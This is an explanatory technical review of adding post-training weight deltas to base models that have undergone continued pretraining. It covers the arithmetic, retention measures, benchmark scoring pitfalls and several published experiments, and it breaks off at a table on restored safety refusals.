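# How well post-training weight differences survive continued pretraining of the base model

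## What a post-training delta is and how its loss is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of training that developers now use. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, across a vast body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also add more questions, because lists of questions occur in ordinary text. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses harmful requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns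 to imitate written examples of good answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning then push the model towards answers that people or an automatic grader rate highly.

Owners of a finished base model often resume next-token prediction on new text, for example to teach it Korean or to add knowledge from medical literature or last year's news. This continued pretraining produces a drifted base, whose weights differ from those that post-training started from. The drifted base has gained knowledge but is still a base model, and turning it into an assistant from scratch is expensive. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, point out that post-training needs large amounts of high-quality labelled data and is hard to do without overfitting. Outsiders may also lack the original post-training data, since a company that releases an assistant's weights may keep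 that data private.

The shortcut is to save the weight changes that post-training made to the old base model and add them to the new one. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to carry chat abilities into new languages. It takes almost no compute, but how much of the assistant's behavior survives depends on how the base model has changed in the meantime.

### The arithmetic

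Let B stand for the weights of the original base and A for the weights of the assistant that post-training made from it. The post-training delta is the difference, weight by weight:

δ = A − B

Papers also call it a chat vector, an instruction residual or a diff vector. If D stands for the weights of the drifted base, the transferred model T is

T = D + αδ

where α is the scaling coefficient. At α = 1 the whole delta goes in, at α = 0.5 half of it. No training takes place. The two models must share an architecture, and Cao and colleagues also require the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), because otherwise the weights do not pair up.

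The drift from continued pretraining is d = D − B, so with α = 1 the transferred model is B + d + δ. Since B + δ = A, this equals A + d, the original assistant with the drift added. If there was no drift, d is zero and the transferred model is exactly A, so subtracting and adding the weights loses nothing by itself. At this strength, every difference between the transferred model and the original assistant comes from d.

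The drift can be much larger than the delta. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), continued pretraining changed the network's components by an average vector length of 2.29, compared with 0.358 for the fine-tuning that followed, though the two stages had different training budgets. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the training stages of several openly released models. Two stretches of Olmo 3's pretraining moved the weights by 37 to 38% of their overall length. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15%, and direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, by roughly 0.01 to 0.1%.

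The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, however. Shiromani also measured how far each change shifts the model's next-token predictions, relative to a random change of the same size. On a mixed sample of text, the pretraining stretches shifted predictions 0.78 and 0.95 times as much as a random change, supervised fine-tuning 5 to 6 times as much, and preference optimisation from 378 to more than 22,000 times as much. Much of what makes a model an assistant is therefore a small change with an unusually large effect for its size, which the recipe adds to a base whose weights may have changed a lot.

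### Why the same delta acts differently on a moved base

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) states that this kind of weight arithmetic usually assumes all the models start from the same weights. Drift breaks this assumption, and a model with two weights is enough to show the effect.

Let the output be w₁ × w₂ × x, where x is the input. The original base has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so its output is 2x. Suppose post-training adds 1 to w₂ and leaves w₁ alone. The output becomes 4x, a gain of 2x. Suppose further that continued pretraining changes only w₁. The delta is still "add 1 to w₂", but its effect is no longer the same:

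| w₁ | Output before the delta | Output after the delta | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no drift) | 2x | 4x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 0.5x | x | 0.5x |
| −1 | −x | −2x | −x |

In the second row the delta has lost three quarters of its effect, and in the third it moves the output in the wrong direction. The drift and the delta change different weights, but they interfere because the model multiplies those weights together. Real networks contain many such products, since each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input.

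The general version needs a loss L, a number that is lower the better a model does on some task. The interaction I between drift and delta is the delta's effect on the drifted base minus its effect on the original one, here with the whole delta added:

I = [L(T) − L(D)] − [L(A) − L(B)] ≈ dᵀHδ

On the right, d and δ are the drift and the delta written as columns with one number per weight, and the ᵀ turns d into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss at the original base. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the slope of the loss along weight j changes as weight i moves. For every pair of weights i and j, the formula multiplies the drift in i by the delta in j and by that entry, then sums the results. A scaling coefficient α multiplies the right-hand side. I is positive when drift has made the delta less useful and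 negative when drift has made it more useful. In the toy model, with the output in place of the loss, only the pair (w₁, w₂) contributes. When w₁ falls from 2 to 0.5, the interaction is −1.5 × x × 1, which equals the drop in the gain from 2x to 0.5x.

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, derive an exact form of this interaction term for any two weight updates by averaging the second derivatives over the whole region between the four models. They also show that it cannot exceed K × ‖d‖ × ‖δ‖, where the double bars denote length and K is the strongest curvature in that region. A small enough drift is therefore safe for a smooth loss. However, they did not establish K for the language models they tested, so the bound cannot be used to calculate how much drift is safe in practice. It also does not cover benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, because those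 scores are not smooth losses.

Tests on real networks give direct evidence that a delta's effect depends on the weights it is added to. That effect is roughly the delta multiplied by the slope of the model's output. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the slope at the original base to describe how a chat vector changes each token's probability, but that slope may be inaccurate once the base's weights have changed. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) tested this on image classifiers by adding a fifth of one task's update to a model already fine-tuned on another task. It scored forecasts of the change in output against the real change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Forecasts using the slope at the receiving model scored 0.949, while those using the slope at the shared pretrained model scored 0.122. The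 gap was narrower in small trials on language models, with scores of 0.97–0.98 and 0.53–0.54 for the largest model, Pythia-1.4B.

When Hidekel and Raviv took the slope at a point equally far from the receiver but in a random direction, the forecast still scored 0.945, so distance did not explain the weaker forecasts. This is a reason to doubt any rule that predicts how well a delta will transfer only from how far the base has moved. However, their receivers had been fine-tuned rather than further pretrained, so the figures support the mechanism but do not estimate its size for a drifted base. For complete merges, even the forecast from the receiving model weakened, to between 0.67 and 0.79. Finding out what a full delta does to a drifted base therefore requires building the transferred model and testing it.

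### Retention, decay and obsolescence

A test score needs something to stand next to it. The natural measure of survival is retention, which sets the transferred model's gain against the gain from fresh post-training, that is, from running post-training again on the drifted base with the same data and recipe:

retention = (transferred model − drifted base) ÷ (fresh post-training − drifted base)

If the drifted base scores 40 on a benchmark, the transferred model 70 and the freshly trained model 80, the old delta adds 30 points and fresh training adds 40, so retention is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Zero means the delta added nothing. If fresh training helped, a negative value means the delta lowered the score, and a value above 100% means it raised the score more than fresh training did. When fresh training adds only a point or two, the ratio is mostly noise and the raw scores are more useful.

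Many experiments lack one of these numbers and so make only one comparison. The easiest is with the drifted base alone, which shows whether the delta still has any effect. This is a weak test, because a base model can score badly just by failing to stop or by not putting its answer where the grading program looks. Cao and colleagues recorded 1.3% on school arithmetic for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, and 50.0% for the version with 8 billion. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so the format of its answers probably explains its low score. If so, almost any assistant training would produce an enormous gain.

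Comparison with the original assistant answers a practical question: does a user who switches to the transferred model get something worse? But it mixes two causes. Rearranging the interaction formula gives

L(T) − L(A) = [L(D) − L(B)] + I

The bracket is the effect of continued pretraining on the base alone. If training on Korean text damaged the base's English arithmetic, the transferred model can fall below the old assistant even though the delta is as effective as before. A better base can cause the opposite error by making it harder to see that the delta has lost part of its effect.

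Only a comparison with fresh post-training shows what a developer loses by reusing a delta instead of repeating post-training. This comparison takes the most work because it requires the training that reusing the delta avoids, and a weak fresh run will make the delta look better than it is. Lin and colleagues could make the comparison because they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of one model on the same data. Huang and colleagues could not make it for the human-feedback stage of Llama 2's chat model because they had no access to the data.

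Cao and colleagues use a substitute that needs no new training. They predict the transferred model's score by adding the difference between the old assistant's and old base's scores to the drifted base's score, which assumes no interaction in units of benchmark points. Across more than 500 evaluation metrics for each model size, the prediction explained over 99% of the variation in actual scores, with a slope of 0.98 that they call the coefficient of transfer efficiency. This is good evidence that the arithmetic broadly works between the official models they tested. The slope does not mean 98% retention, however, because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that two similar assistants' scores would correlate closely across hundreds of them regardless of what happened to the delta, and because the calculation includes no freshly trained model.

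A shortfall against a newer assistant can come from decay, where the old delta fits the drifted base badly, or from obsolescence, where newer post-training teaches more. Post-training the new base with the old recipe separates the two. Decay is the resulting model's lead over the transferred model, and obsolescence is the newest assistant's lead over the resulting model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Cao and colleagues scored the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 assistant at 27.6%, the same delta on the Llama 3.1 base at 28.9%, and the official Llama 3.1 assistant at 49.7%. Obsolescence probably accounts for most of the 21-point gap between the last two, since the old assistant also scored far below the new one, but measuring its share would require running the old recipe on the new base.

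### The benchmarks

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or an answer without commas. The checks cover only form, so a poor answer of the right length passes. Strict scoring checks the answer as it stands. Loose scoring checks it again after removing markdown emphasis, the first line or the last line, so that an opening pleasantry does not cause an otherwise correct answer to fail. Each method can report either the share of individual instructions followed or the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. Under strict scoring, PaLM 2 S got 55.76% by instruction and 43.07% by prompt in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Lin and colleagues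 report 76.6% on IFEval for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 assistant, while Cao and colleagues report 66.2% for the same assistant. IFEval scores can therefore be compared within a paper, but comparing them across papers is risky.

GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. Graders commonly extract the final number from a reply in one of two ways. Strict matching accepts only a number in a fixed template, such as after four hash signs or, in the step-by-step variant that *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses, after the words "The answer is". Flexible matching takes the last number in the reply. *Robust and Efficient Fine-tuning of LLMs with Bayesian Reparameterization of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) recommends reporting both, which helps to separate reasoning from the ability to follow a format. The two scores can differ widely.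 In *zip2zip++* (2026), an unmodified Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% under strict matching and 75% under flexible matching.

Neither rule is reliable by itself. In the same work, a larger model solved problems correctly but then went on to a new one instead of stopping, so flexible matching picked up the wrong number. Its score rose from 49% to 70% once the graders took the number in the template where there was one. In *vSkipper* (2026), a version of a model that skips some of its layers scored 5.5 points below the original under flexible matching but 5.3 points above it under strict matching. The original had missed the template in a fifth of its answers, while the altered version sometimes ended with a line such as "Confidence: 95%", which the flexible rule read as an answer of 95. A damaged delta could plausibly cause either fault without affecting the model's arithmetic.

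Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so researchers have another model score the answers. Huang and colleagues used the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 questions in eight categories. They gave GPT-4's own answers 10 points and had GPT-4 score every other model's answers from 0 to 10 for qualities such as usefulness, correctness and use of language. Such scores reflect qualities that no program can check, but Zhou and colleagues warn that they are only as reliable as the model doing the scoring.

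Safety tests measure the share of answers that a judge finds unsafe, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories, including insults, crime, privacy and physical harm, and had GPT-3.5 classify the replies. One percentage point within a category is therefore two answers. A low unsafe rate is ambiguous because a reply too garbled to be useful can count as safe, as a proper refusal does, so the rate should be read alongside a measure of general competence.

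## More text of a familiar kind: Llama 3 after up to a billion tokens of news

A delta is most likely to survive when the new text resembles what the base model has already trained on. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) at Samsung Research tested something close to that case in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They continued pretraining the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 base on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of recent news, then added the original Llama 3 delta at full strength to each resulting base. Few studies vary the amount of new text like this, but the amounts are small for pretraining. Llama 3.1 8B, the next release, was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), and a billion is less than a hundredth of a percent of that.

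### The experiment

To get text that Llama could not have seen, Jindal and colleagues used the news crawler Fundus to scrape about 2 million articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, with an average length of 650 tokens. They packed the articles into training sequences of 4,096 tokens and masked them from one another, so that the model never used one article to predict the words of another. They cite an existing training recipe that limits forgetting, but they do not give the learning rate (the size of each training step) or say how much old text, if any, they mixed in. The token counts are also a little uncertain. Their compute estimate assumes five passes over the 100 million tokens, and if the actual runs did the same, the model processed five times the stated number of tokens.

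They scored every model on nine benchmarks with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used testing program. IFEval prompts included no examples, while each GSM8K prompt included five solved problems, a difference that matters for the results. None of the benchmarks covers the news in the corpus, so the experiment tests whether the assistant's old abilities survived, not whether the transferred model knows anything about 2024.

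The table gives the scores in percent for three models: the drifted base, the transferred model, and the Llama 3 assistant after training directly on the same news. Before any training on the news, the last two are both the original assistant.

| Test | Model | No new text | 100M tokens | 500M tokens | 1B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | Drifted base | 9.06 | 8.69 | 9.61 | 9.80 |
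| | Transferred model | 35.30 | 37.52 | 36.78 | 37.52 |
| | Assistant trained on news | 35.30 | 29.21 | 26.80 | 22.55 |
| GSM8K, flexible matching | Drifted base | 49.58 | 48.14 | 47.54 | 47.08 |
| | Transferred model | 75.06 | 74.83 | 73.92 | 73.16 |
| | Assistant trained on news | 75.06 | 69.22 | 68.08 | 68.01 |
| GSM8K, strict matching | Drifted base | 49.20 | 34.04 | 36.62 | 39.04 |
| | Transferred model | 74.98 | 46.93 | 55.27 | 49.51 |
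| | Assistant trained on news | 74.98 | 65.35 | 59.74 | 55.42 |

### Instruction following and arithmetic

On IFEval, the delta works as well after a billion tokens as it did before. The transferred model scores 37.52%, compared with 35.30% for the original assistant, but that difference is only twelve of IFEval's 541 prompts and could easily be chance.

That line is oddly low. The same Llama 3 assistant scored about twice as high in tests by Cao and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. A likely reason is that Jindal and colleagues left out the chat template, the special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, since they never mention using one. If so, comparisons within their table would still be valid, but they would have tested every assistant outside its normal working conditions and missed any fault that appears only in formatted conversation.

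With the delta applied, the arithmetic score under flexible matching falls by 1.9 points over the billion tokens, or 25 of 1,319 problems. The delta probably didn't cause this drop, because the base without it falls by 2.5 points over the same range. The delta adds 25.5 points to the original base and 26.1 to the most drifted one.

On a few tests, the delta gives a higher score when added to the news-trained base than when added to the original base. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it raised the original base by 1.7 points, from 62.14% to 63.83%, and the base trained on a billion tokens of news by 3.9 points, to 67.51%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the transferred model scores 56.17% and the original assistant 51.67%, though most of that improvement was already present in the news-trained base. Jindal and colleagues don't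 explain these gains. Training the assistant directly on news also raised its MMLU score, to 65.52%, so news text seems to help on this test whether the assistant is trained on it directly or built by adding the delta to a news-trained base.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Strict matching gives very different results for the same GSM8K answers. After only 100 million tokens, the transferred model scores 28 points below the original assistant, and the gap stays large with further training.

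In the harness's standard version, the five solved examples in the prompt all end with the template that strict matching requires. A correct reply that ends "so she earns 18 dollars" therefore passes only under the flexible rule. The original assistant's scores under the two rules differed by 0.08 points, while the transferred models' scores differ by 27.9, 18.7 and 23.7 points. Their arithmetic is nearly intact, so the loss is mostly in following the examples' answer format. Jindal and colleagues print no sample replies, so it is unclear what the models write instead.

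Someone reading the replies might not notice, but a program that looks for the answer in a fixed place would miss between a quarter and somewhat over a third of the correct answers.

The delta does not seem to be the cause, because the drifted base has the same problem before the delta is added. Its strict score drops from 49.20% to 34.04% after 100 million tokens and then rises to 39.04%, while its flexible score barely changes. Training on news stories, which do not consist of solved problems with identical endings, apparently weakened the base's tendency to continue such a pattern.

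The base model's decline explains only part of the loss. At a billion tokens, the transferred model scores 25.5 points below the original assistant on strict matching. The base's decline accounts for 10.2 of those points. The other 15.3 are lost because the delta now adds only 10.5 points, down from 25.8. At 100 million tokens, the base accounts for 15.2 points of the loss and the delta for 12.9. At 500 million, the base accounts for 12.6 and the delta for 7.1.

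Counting in percentage points slightly overstates the delta's share of the loss, because a model that solves more problems has more correct answers to misformat. If the transferred model formatted the same share of its correct answers properly as the drifted base does (roughly 71, 77 and 83% at the three token counts), it would score about 53, 57 and 61%. It actually scores 47, 55 and 50%. By this estimate, the base accounts for most of the loss at the two smaller token counts but only about half at a billion tokens, where the transferred model got worse while the base was recovering.

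The delta may have been unable to repair the damage because it does nothing to make a model follow the examples' format. The original base scored 49.58% under the flexible rule and 49.20% under the strict one, so it already copied the template almost every time it got an answer right, and post-training had little to add. On IFEval, by contrast, the base follows hardly any of the instructions, so the delta supplies nearly all of the behaviour, and that behaviour survives. If this explanation is right, abilities that an assistant inherits from its base are more fragile in a transfer than those it acquires in post-training, but this is a conjecture from one experiment.

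None of this is visible in the average. Across the sixteen scores that Jindal and colleagues report, the transferred model averages 63.12% after a billion tokens and the original assistant 62.94%. Strict GSM8K is only one of the sixteen, so a 25-point loss there lowers the average by just 1.6 points, and small gains on other scores offset it.

### Training the assistant itself

Instead of subtracting and adding weights, a developer could train the finished assistant directly on the news. Jindal and colleagues advise against this, and their IFEval results support them. The assistant's strict accuracy falls with each increase in the amount of news, from 35.30% to 22.55%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its score drops from 39.70% to 35.52%, level with the base model trained on the news, while the transferred model scores 40.27%. Scores on tests of common sense and elementary science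 hardly change under either method.

Strict GSM8K is the exception: the assistant trained on news beats the transferred model at all three doses, by 18 points at the smallest and 6 at the largest. But the assistant's score falls steadily with more news text, while the transferred model's goes up and down without a clear trend.

Both methods add a change from news training to the original assistant's weights, A. The transferred model is A + d, where d is the change that news training made to the base model. The assistant trained directly on news is A + d′, where d′ is the change that the same news made to the assistant. The difference between their IFEval scores, 37.52% and 22.55%, therefore comes entirely from where the news training started. One plausible reason is that an assistant's habits, which a base model lacks, make ordinary news text harder to predict, so training the assistant on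 news would weaken them.

Researchers who train assistants directly usually take precautions. *IKnow* (2025) describes rewriting the new text as requests and replies, for instance by hiding a word or phrase in a sentence and asking the model to supply it, so that the training data keeps the format of a conversation. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen assistants, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of unaltered German medical text, then blended each one's weights with those of the original assistant. The result is roughly A + t·d′, with t between 0 and 1, so blending restores the old behaviour by undoing part of the new training, whereas a transfer keeps all of the drift.

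Doll and colleagues report mixed results. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, came to rate the adapted models' answers above the originals'. These ratings reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for scores on medical questions. Much of the early improvement was in style, and on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the marking criteria, only two of the eight models outscored the assistants they came from. All these scores come from blended models, so they do not show how much instruction following the training destroyed or how much the blending restored.

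### Larger doses and the missing comparison

Jindal and colleagues describe post-training the drifted base afresh as one of their two settings, but they never did it, and Meta has not released the data used to post-train Llama 3's assistant. Retention cannot be calculated without a freshly post-trained model for comparison. The transferred model matches the old assistant on IFEval, but fresh post-training might have done better, and it might or might not have restored the answer format. The paper reports only one run for each amount of news text, so the rises and falls in the strict scores could be noise. It does not test refusals or harmful requests.

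They estimate that Llama 3's instruction tuning took about 2,048 times as much computing as continued pretraining on 100 million tokens. This figure is the ratio of the two token counts, and it assumes that each of 25 million tuning samples fills a window of 8,192 tokens. For a billion tokens of news, the same calculation gives about 205. The first author's blog post, *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), presents the larger figure as the advantage of reusing the delta. But the estimate compares post-training with the news training, which a developer has to do either way. Reusing the delta adds only one subtraction and one addition per weight, so it saves more computing than the estimate implies.

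The 2025 workshop version, *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, still stops at a billion tokens, but the method has since been used after much longer training. A partnership of Brazilian organisations and Google DeepMind built GAIA, a Portuguese assistant, by training the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 base on about 13 billion tokens and then adding the old delta to restore instruction following, according to Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model*. CEIA-UFG's model card, *Gemma 3 Gaia PT BR 4b it*, reports that GAIA scored 70.0% on Brazil's 2024 national school-leaving exam, against 65.6% for the original Gemma assistant, or four more correct answers in every ninety. On the other three Brazilian tests, the two models scored within a point of each other. So the model still worked after training on thirteen times as many tokens as in the largest news run. But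 all four tests are multiple-choice, which a decent base model can often pass without the delta, and the developers published no IFEval or safety scores.

Öncel and colleagues ran the other half of the missing experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6 billion and on 40 billion tokens of educational web pages from after its knowledge cutoff, and then post-trained it afresh with Tulu 3, an openly available set of data and methods. They added no old delta and did not test instruction following, so their scores can't be compared with those of Jindal and colleagues. Their results do show that training on large amounts of familiar text can leave a base model's abilities largely intact, since its average over thirteen standard benchmarks moved by less than a point. Much of this text was very familiar, because 60 to 70% of the addresses in these web crawls had appeared in earlier ones. Many individual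 answers still changed while the averages stayed stable. On true-or-false questions about older news, 8.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong.

Their runs also cast doubt on token count as a measure of drift. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama model with no extra pretraining answered 38% of multiple-choice questions about post-cutoff news correctly. Extra pretraining on 6 billion tokens of new text raised this to 42%, or to 47% at ten times the learning rate. Pretraining on 40 billion tokens of somewhat lower quality, at the lower rate, raised it only to 39%. How much a model learns from new text evidently depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and which Jindal and colleagues left out.

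## Specialist knowledge: domain training, tool use and refusals

News resembles much of what a base model has already read, but model owners often want to add information it has never seen. Cao and colleagues tested an extreme case by continuing to pretrain the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 base models on a single document, a profile of an invented neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy. They then added the old post-training delta at full strength and asked the resulting models 60 questions about the document. The 70B Llama 3.1 assistant graded the answers with the document in its prompt.

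The original assistants got every question wrong, while both transferred models got 46 of the 60 right. The new knowledge therefore survived the addition of the delta. The cost to other abilities was uneven, as these scores in percent show:

| Test | 8B, original assistant | 8B, transferred model | 70B, original assistant | 70B, transferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the new document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
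| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.4 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| MBPP EvalPlus (coding) | 70.4 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| BFCL (tool calling) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |
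| GPQA (hard science questions) | 29.7 | 29.2 | 46.7 | 42.6 |

### Tool calling fell first

The biggest loss at 8B is 11.4 points on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions with the right names and arguments. The evidence for a loss in coding is weaker, because HumanEval's 9.1-point drop is only 15 of 164 problems and the other coding test rose by a point. Arithmetic scores held up in English but fell by 7.2 points on the multilingual version of the test.

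The tool-calling result counts against the idea, suggested by the news experiment, that abilities inherited from the base are the fragile ones. Cao and colleagues note that models normally learn to call tools only in post-training, so the delta must have supplied most of this ability. The delta also supplied much of the instruction following, which survived. Tool calling may be more fragile because a single wrong argument makes a call useless.

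Cao and colleagues offer three explanations for the losses. The first is transfer efficiency, their coefficient of 0.98, but this describes a loss without explaining it, and a 2% loss would lower the BFCL score by only about 1.4 points. The second is variation between evaluation runs. The unchanged 70B assistant scores 75.7% on BFCL in this experiment and 77.9% elsewhere in the paper, so variation could account for a good part of the 70B model's 4.4-point drop, but hardly for the 8B model's 11.4-point drop. The third is that they skipped annealing, the practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

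The experiment also can't separate damage to the base from a bad fit between base and delta, because Cao and colleagues give no scores for the drifted bases and did no fresh post-training. They say only that the delta came from "the prior post-training phase", which probably means Llama 3.1's own post-training. If so, the transferred model is the original assistant plus the drift, and the document caused any real loss.

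A document of about 1,200 words was enough to do this. The 8B model trained for 125 steps on sequences of 512 tokens, with a batch size of one on eight GPUs. That makes 64,000 tokens if the batch size is the total across GPUs, or 512,000 if each GPU had its own sequence. Even the larger figure is about a two-hundredth of the smallest amount of news that Jindal and colleagues used. The model must have trained on the same few pages dozens or hundreds of times, which may have done more harm than the same number of varied tokens would have. However, the news experiment did not test coding or tool calling, so it could have missed a similar loss.

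A sample reply supports the repetition theory. When asked for Dr. Fantasy's real name, the 8B model gave it correctly and then recited the next few sentences of the document almost word for word. The 70B model gave the name and stopped. The 70B model's losses may be smaller because its size makes it more robust or because it trained for only 60 steps.

### Scaling the knowledge and the delta separately

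If drift and delta interfere with each other, a developer can weaken both. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, did this by treating the two as separate additions to the original base. With B, d and δ as before, their model is

T = B + κd + αδ

where κ scales the new knowledge and α scales the post-training. To get d, they freeze the base and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to predict the next token of the new text. They then add both at half strength, which they found worked well across their models and datasets.

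The interaction formula gives a reason to expect scaling both changes to help. The interference between them becomes roughly κα × dᵀHδ, so at κ = α = 0.5 it falls to a quarter of its full size, while each change keeps about half of its own effect.

Fleshman and Van Durme trained adapters on news articles from 2020. They then tested the models on questions about those articles, and on unrelated questions from a standard set to check for forgetting. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the exact reference answer.

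| Model | Version | Questions about the news | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original assistant | 19 | 34 |
| | Assistant trained on the news | 22 | 22 |
| | RE-Adapt | 27 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | Original assistant | 16 | 22 |
| | Assistant trained on the news | 21 | 13 |
| | RE-Adapt | 22 | 23 |
| Gemma 7B | Original assistant | 9 | 12 |
| | Assistant trained on the news | 18 | 12 |
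| | RE-Adapt | 18 | 17 |

RE-Adapt matched or beat direct training on the news questions and avoided the forgetting that direct training caused in Llama and Mistral. It still helped when the model could look things up. With the right article in the prompt, the original Llama 3 assistant scored 58% on the news questions and the RE-Adapt version scored 64%.

Some of this improvement is unrelated to drift, though, since Fleshman and Van Durme found that weakening the delta improved Llama 3's answers to the unrelated questions even without new training. They tested only question answering, and their scoring accepts the right answer anywhere in a reply, so it would miss rambling or a broken format. Halving the delta might also leave the model able to recall facts but less able to refuse dangerous requests.

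Deng, Bai and Ren (2024), in *ChipAlign*, used a similar compromise after much heavier training. They started with ChipNeMo, a version of Llama 2 70B that had been further pretrained on 24 billion tokens of chip-design documents and code, then fine-tuned on 57,000 instruction examples. It knew about chips but had become poor at following instructions, so they blended its weights with those of the Llama 2 chat model, at a setting of 0.6 in favour of the chip model. The blend follows a curve, but the result is approximately B + 0.6d + 0.4δ, where d includes the chip model's own fine-tuning. It improved IFEval by up to 26.6% over existing chip models and kept a comparable level of chip knowledge. Part of a delta can therefore still help after 24 billion tokens of specialist text, although the blend also removed part of the drift.

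### Letting the assistant guide the domain training

RE-Adapt changes how the pieces are combined after training. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, published in May, instead change the domain training itself so that its result will fit the assistant better. The assistant first reads every answer in the training data, and for each token the method records q, the probability that the assistant gave to that token. An adapter on the base model then learns from the same answers, but each token's contribution to the loss is multiplied by its q:

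GIFT loss = sum over tokens of q × (ordinary loss on that token)

A token the assistant gave a probability of 0.9 therefore counts eighteen times as much as one it gave 0.05. The idea is that many words in a model answer are matters of style, and training the base to copy wording the assistant would never use makes the later combination worse. The adapter is then added to the assistant at full strength, which gives the same weights as adding the delta to the adapted base.

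Ruan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary full-strength transfer and with RE-Adapt's half-strength version. The figures are percentages, averaged over five sets of problems for maths and three for medicine.

| Model and subject | Original assistant | Full-strength transfer | RE-Adapt, half strength | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 16.8 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 16.5 | 16.7 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
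| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 41.3 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, maths | 16.8 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 65.1 | 63.1 | 68.8 |

GIFT has the best result in every row of the table. The table also suggests that half strength is a poor general setting, since it did worse than full strength everywhere and Llama 3.1 lost over a third of its original maths score. The test may be part of the reason. For maths, Ruan and colleagues drew sixteen random samples per problem, and a model with only half its post-training is probably more erratic when sampled.

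The assistant's guidance explains less of GIFT's success than the name suggests. On Qwen 2.5, ordinary training scored 38.0%, weighting each token by the *base* model's confidence scored 41.0%, and weighting by the assistant's confidence scored 42.9%. About three fifths of the gain therefore came from giving less weight to unlikely tokens, whichever model identified them. But only the version with the assistant's guidance beat the original assistant.

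GIFT trained on 2,000 worked maths solutions and 10,000 medical exam questions with answers, so it has not shown that its weighting can make raw-text training safe for a delta. The weighting could even hinder the base from learning new facts. An assistant with no knowledge of Dr. Fantasy would give almost no probability to "Elliot" as his first name, so the base would hardly learn it.

### Adding the delta restores refusals in medicine and finance

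None of the tests in the Dr. Fantasy or RE-Adapt experiments measured whether the model still refused harmful requests. Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, did measure this. They took two published versions of the Llama 3 8B base, one specialised in medicine and one in finance, and added the full delta from Meta's Llama 3 assistant. They then counted safe answers to 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies (the red-team set) and to 3,021 prompts from a second collection, BeaverTails. Other models classified the answers. Here higher is better:

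| Model | Medicine, red-team set | Medicine, BeaverTails | Finance, red-team set | Finance, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 22.6 | 70.9 | 22.6 | 70.9 |
| Domain model | 29.7 | 67.8 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| Domain model after preference training | 45.8 | 81.5 | 49.6 | 83.7 |
| Domain model plus old delta | 98.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Original assistant | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

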